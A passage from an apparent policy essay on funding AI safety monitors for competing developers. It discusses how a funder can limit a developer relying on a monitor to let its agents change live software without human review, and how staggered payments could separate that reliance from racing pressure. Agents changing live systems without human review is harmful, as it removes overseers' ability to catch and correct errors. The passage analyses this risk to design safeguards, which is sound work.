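The fund can also ask for these plans before the award. If they show that B plans to let its agents change live software without human review once the monitor is running, the fund can limit that use of the extra safety in the contract or pay less for the monitor.

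Without such a document, it is hard to know why a developer became less careful. In the laboratory study *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option. If B shortens its testing a month after the monitor arrives, it may be relying on the monitor, or it may be responding to a better model that C has just released. Staggered payments would help distinguish these explanations if every developer cut its testing soon after its own safeguard arrived, whether or not it was behind. With only three developers, that pattern would be a reason to investigate, not proof.
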